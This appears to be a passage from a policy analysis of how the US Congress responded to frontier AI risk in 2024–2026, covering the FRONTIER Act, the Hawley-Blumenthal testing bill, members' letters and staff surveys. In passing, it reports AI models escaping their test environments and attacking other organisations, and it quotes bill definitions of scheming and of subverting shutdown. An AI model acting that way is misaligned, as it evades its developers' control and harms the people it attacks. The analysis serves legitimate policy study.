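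The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, came much closer to a one-to-one exchange. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would preempt state laws only on the three subjects that Bullock listed. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that deploy AI and enforce general laws. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its developer or user", so the bill addresses loss of control more directly than most of the letters defending state laws.

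The federal proposal still has gaps. Its duty to write a safety plan would apply only to frontier developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, while California's main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI development spending over three years would have to write a plan under California's law but not under the federal one. The federal law would still require it to publish reports on its models and report serious incidents. The summary also gives no end date for preemption, while preemption under the June draft would have lapsed after three years. It doesn't list any protection for whistleblowers, although state whistleblower laws seem to fall outside the three subjects.

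On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", in which the federal law would set a minimum and states could keep or pass stricter rules. This would give safety groups nearly everything they had asked for. Developers would have to follow the federal law and also check every state for stricter rules, so industry would get much less of what it wanted. That would remove most of NetChoice's reason for tolerating audits.

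Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide whether the state or federal law is stricter. A state might require safety reports every month but exempt more companies than Congress does, and each side could claim its preferred law was more protective. Broadband Breakfast listed this question among those for a panel on 1 December.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, which wrote the original moratorium. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January. Trahan's party will then control the House, but a reintroduced bill will still need enough votes to override a veto or the signature of a president who wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

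## Which messages changed what congressional offices did?

Congressional offices did much more about frontier risk in 2026 than in 2024. The dates and wording of members' letters suggest that events at AI companies caused most of the change. Advocates probably helped by supplying ideas that offices could use once those events happened, but this is harder to show because the actions easiest to trace to an advocate are also the least informative.

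| What an office does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a meeting | The group has access | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Makes a statement or signs a letter | The member is willing to hold the view in public | Who wrote the text, and whether the member will work on the issue |
| Introduces a bill | Staff have turned a worry into legal duties | Whether the sponsor expects it to pass |
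| Votes in committee or on the floor | Enough colleagues agree | Which argument persuaded them |
| Helps to pass a law | Companies have to act differently | Who deserves the credit |

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier developers. The Senate did vote to remove the moratorium, but safety groups were only one part of the coalition behind that vote. The evidence on whether messages about frontier risk changed what offices did therefore consists almost entirely of meetings, letters and bills.

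### The low point in 2024

On 15 May 2024, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators published a policy roadmap for AI. They had hosted nine forums with more than 150 experts, including one that both Max Tegmark and Marc Andreessen attended. The senators mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in the roadmap's introduction. Further on, they asked Senate committees to define artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and to work out when the law should require tests before a model's release.

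The senators left study of the risk to committees. They were much more specific about money, and wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that most reactions to the roadmap were negative, though IBM's chief executive commended it.

The House task force, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, reported that December. It preferred "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", in which existing agencies each handle AI in their own field, and thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to act at once (Fox News, *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*). The Center for AI Policy complained in an opinion piece that the 273-page report used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote, and did not discuss AI agents escaping human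 control (*How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety*).

Anyone can check the word count, even though the Center wanted a new federal agency and was bound to be disappointed. The Center made the complaint about human control in a press release titled *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report*. A lobbying group has to stay on good terms with the offices it visits, so its public praise is poor evidence that it got what it wanted.

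After a year of meetings with safety groups, Lieu and Obernolte, the two House members with the most influence over AI policy, were asking for something more concrete. Politico had reported that year that Lieu had already gone from alarm to asking which specific harm a law would stop. Obernolte told the newspaper that AI's possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots".

### A bill that came before the incidents

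The first clear sign of renewed interest came on 29 September 2025, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on testing frontier models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require anyone who developed a system with more than 10^26 training operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. The department could ask for the system's code, training data and weights. A developer who refused, or who released a model without taking part, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

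The bill sets no passing score, so a developer whose model failed every test could still release it, as long as the developer had cooperated. The tests are meant to give Congress evidence for a permanent oversight system, which the department would have to propose within 360 days. The department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

The bill's list of adverse incidents begins with loss of control and also includes "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives its designers or operators. The definition of loss of control is too broad. It covers a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism, but also one that "operates beyond the scope intended", which could describe a homework chatbot that gives tax advice. Counting incidents under this definition would give officials a very large number that was a poor measure of danger.

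These terms come from AI safety research, so the ideas had reached the sponsors' staff, though the text does not show whether they came through a lobbyist, a fellow or an aide's own reading. The bill does show that at least some people in Congress took loss of control seriously before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents do not explain the whole shift.

### How members' wording changed

Early letters were about people misusing AI. On 2 December 2025, Senators Hassan, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to attack 30 organisations (Hassan and Ernst, 2025).

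At a House Oversight roundtable on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Representative Min's website, says that Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." Atkinson also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously.

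On 13 May, 19 House Republicans and 16 Democrats wrote to the national cyber director about frontier AI. The letter, released by the Office of Representative Latta (2026), is mostly about the thousands of software flaws that Mythos had found. The members asked for a plan to handle the flaws and a voluntary scheme to give trusted defenders early access to such models. They also wanted the government to watch for sudden jumps in what models could do, including help with biological weapons and AI research, but they did not mention loss of control.

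The four members who later led the main House bills, Lieu, Obernolte, Lori Trahan and Nathaniel Moran, all signed the letter. Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) called it an escalation in pressure on the administration. But its requests were mild, which may explain why so many lawmakers from both parties signed. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, questioned reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

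After the Hugging Face break-in, members began to write about AI acting on its own. On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and attacked other organisations, and that these incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine". They also warned of mass unemployment. All 19 signers were Democrats, and only one, Ro Khanna of California, had signed the May letter.

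In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, which was almost a year old. They now had a much better argument for it, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger to computer systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### What surveys of staff can add

The available surveys measure what congressional aides expect or prefer, and they don't show which message changed an aide's mind about frontier risk.

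In an April 2026 survey of senior staff, 11 percent thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before the end of its term, compared with 43 percent for children's online safety (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). Eighteen percent of Republicans thought an AI framework was likely, compared with 5 percent of Democrats. In a 2023 edition of the survey, 13 percent expected AI regulation that year, and Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to expect it. Few senior aides expected a law at either time, but the two results don't show a trend because the questions differ and a "framework" in 2026 could mean preemption.

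In a survey by CNCT's Capitol Pulse, 86 percent of aides said government, rather than industry, should be the first to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Republican staff and 96 percent of Democratic staff. These figures come from HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI*, a post on a site for congressional aides that gives no sample size. The overall figure is the average of the two parties' results, and it is inconsistent with the post's figures by age, which are 88 percent for aides over 30 and 94 percent for younger ones. Aides who wanted a single weak federal rule could also have answered "government".

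In another survey from the same series, 57 percent of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties (HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*). If that is right, staff were less divided over preemption than members were.

*I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a June 2026 article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, sorted 256 members by their views on AI, using their public statements and bills. The reporter then emailed every member to check the result, and got ten interviews and 38 written statements. The article classified nearly 70 percent of the Republicans as positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats as critical. But a member could count as positive for wanting faster permits for data centers, so the categories are weak evidence of members' views on frontier risk.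 The results also don't reflect the break-in, because the article dates from June.

Aides may also be getting their information from AI itself. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27 percent said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025.

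### What caused the shift?

| Event in 2026 | What members did | Time after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April | Held the House roundtable | 9 days |
| | Sent the letter with 35 signers | 36 days |
| OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July | Introduced the Lieu-Moran shutdown bill | 2 days |
| | Sent the Casar letter | 20 days |
| AI company employees warned publicly of extinction in September | Asked for a vote on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | About a week |

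The wording of the May letter is better evidence of Mythos's influence than timing alone, since the committee had probably planned the roundtable before Mythos. The letter names Mythos in its second paragraph and repeats Anthropic's account of what the model found. Mythos also reportedly convinced Trahan that a federal law was urgent. But the alarm over Mythos was mainly about hacking, so it does not explain why members later wrote about AI escaping control.

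The break-in explains that much better. It also let Lieu answer his question from 2024, because he could now point to a particular harm and propose a remedy for it. Hawley announced plans for a Senate subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, calling its conduct "reckless" (LaCasse). Hawley and Blumenthal used the news to promote a bill they already wanted, as members do, so the break-in explains their push for a vote but not their decision to write the bill.

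Concern in Congress was low in 2024, after a year of advocates' meetings, and rose sharply in 2026, after the Center for AI Policy had closed. If the meetings had been the main cause, concern should have grown as they accumulated. The pattern fits Green-Lowe's plan of waiting for a crisis, but it also fits the possibility that the meetings made no difference. Without records from the offices, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

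The letters contain a few clues about influence. The May letter's footnotes cite Anthropic, OpenAI and, twice, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, but not ARI, Encode or the Center for AI Safety. Ten days before the Casar letter, ARI and Encode signed Public Citizen's open letter about the break-in. But Casar's group made a different request and raised job losses and Anthropic's test incidents, which the open letter did not mention. Casar's group and the open letter's signers were probably reacting to the same news.

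The events also changed what advocates said. On 16 September, ARI and its partners told Senate leaders that advanced AI posed "plausibly existential risks to humanity" and complained that companies had not been open about "loss-of-control incidents" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). ARI had put similar language near the end of its letters in May. Hawley and Blumenthal had by then been using such language for a year, ahead of ARI, one of the main safety groups.

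Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the timing. Large majorities already wanted AI rules in 2025, when Congress did little. A July 2026 poll found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test (Baeza Garcia, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, 2026). By October, most voters thought Congress was not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). But voters may have started raising the subject more often. Representative Bill Foster said AI was consistently among the top issues he heard about at home. The November election results came too late to explain any of these letters, though members may have acted with the election in mind.

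Most company requests for rules also came after members of Congress had begun to act. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices and urged them to "act now" on safety legislation. By then the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was almost a year old and Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act was seven weeks old. OpenAI's chief executive had also asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, without result. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown for financial reasons. They may be right, but the companies' requests seem to have influenced Congress less than their disclosures of what their models had done.

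The hardest case to explain is a Senate bill that Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. People close to the talks said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive. But aides told reporters that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). The resignation may have added urgency to that older effort, and perhaps led the senators to consider a stronger duty for developers. They discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

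None of this led to a vote. Johnson, who controlled which bills reached the House floor, said AI companies could "self-police" and that America would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium on AI development. Industry groups had made similar arguments to Congress for three years, but President Trump also held this position, so lobbying may have had little influence on Johnson. In the Senate, Cruz and Klobuchar said on 29 September that no committee would act before the election. Cruz blamed the lack of a bipartisan agreement and said he was "frustrated" (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

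### Did the "doomer" label matter?

No public evidence shows that the "doomer" label changed what any congressional office did. Such evidence might be a member withdrawing from a bill, an office ceasing to meet with a group, or an aide saying that the label caused either. The closest case is the House Science Committee's 2023 letter. It reportedly reflected concern about RAND's funding, but the members' stated objections were to the grant process and the quality of the research.

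The administration's attacks in September 2026 were a harder test because they came from a Republican president's own team. Hawley asked for a vote on his bill in the same week that Trump called the danger a "hoax". Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected the word, although he wanted industry to lead on rules. But the Senate talks stalled two weeks later. Trump's opposition may have contributed, though senators could have deferred to him without accepting any claims about effective altruists.

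Congressional offices care how they are labeled. When NOTUS told members how it had classified them, anxious press aides called to say that "critical" was too simple, and the reporter moved about a dozen Democrats out of that category. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned at the April roundtable of "a revolution on our hands". He then sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". These offices did not want to look hostile to AI, and some may have avoided safety groups because of this, though they would have had little reason to announce it.
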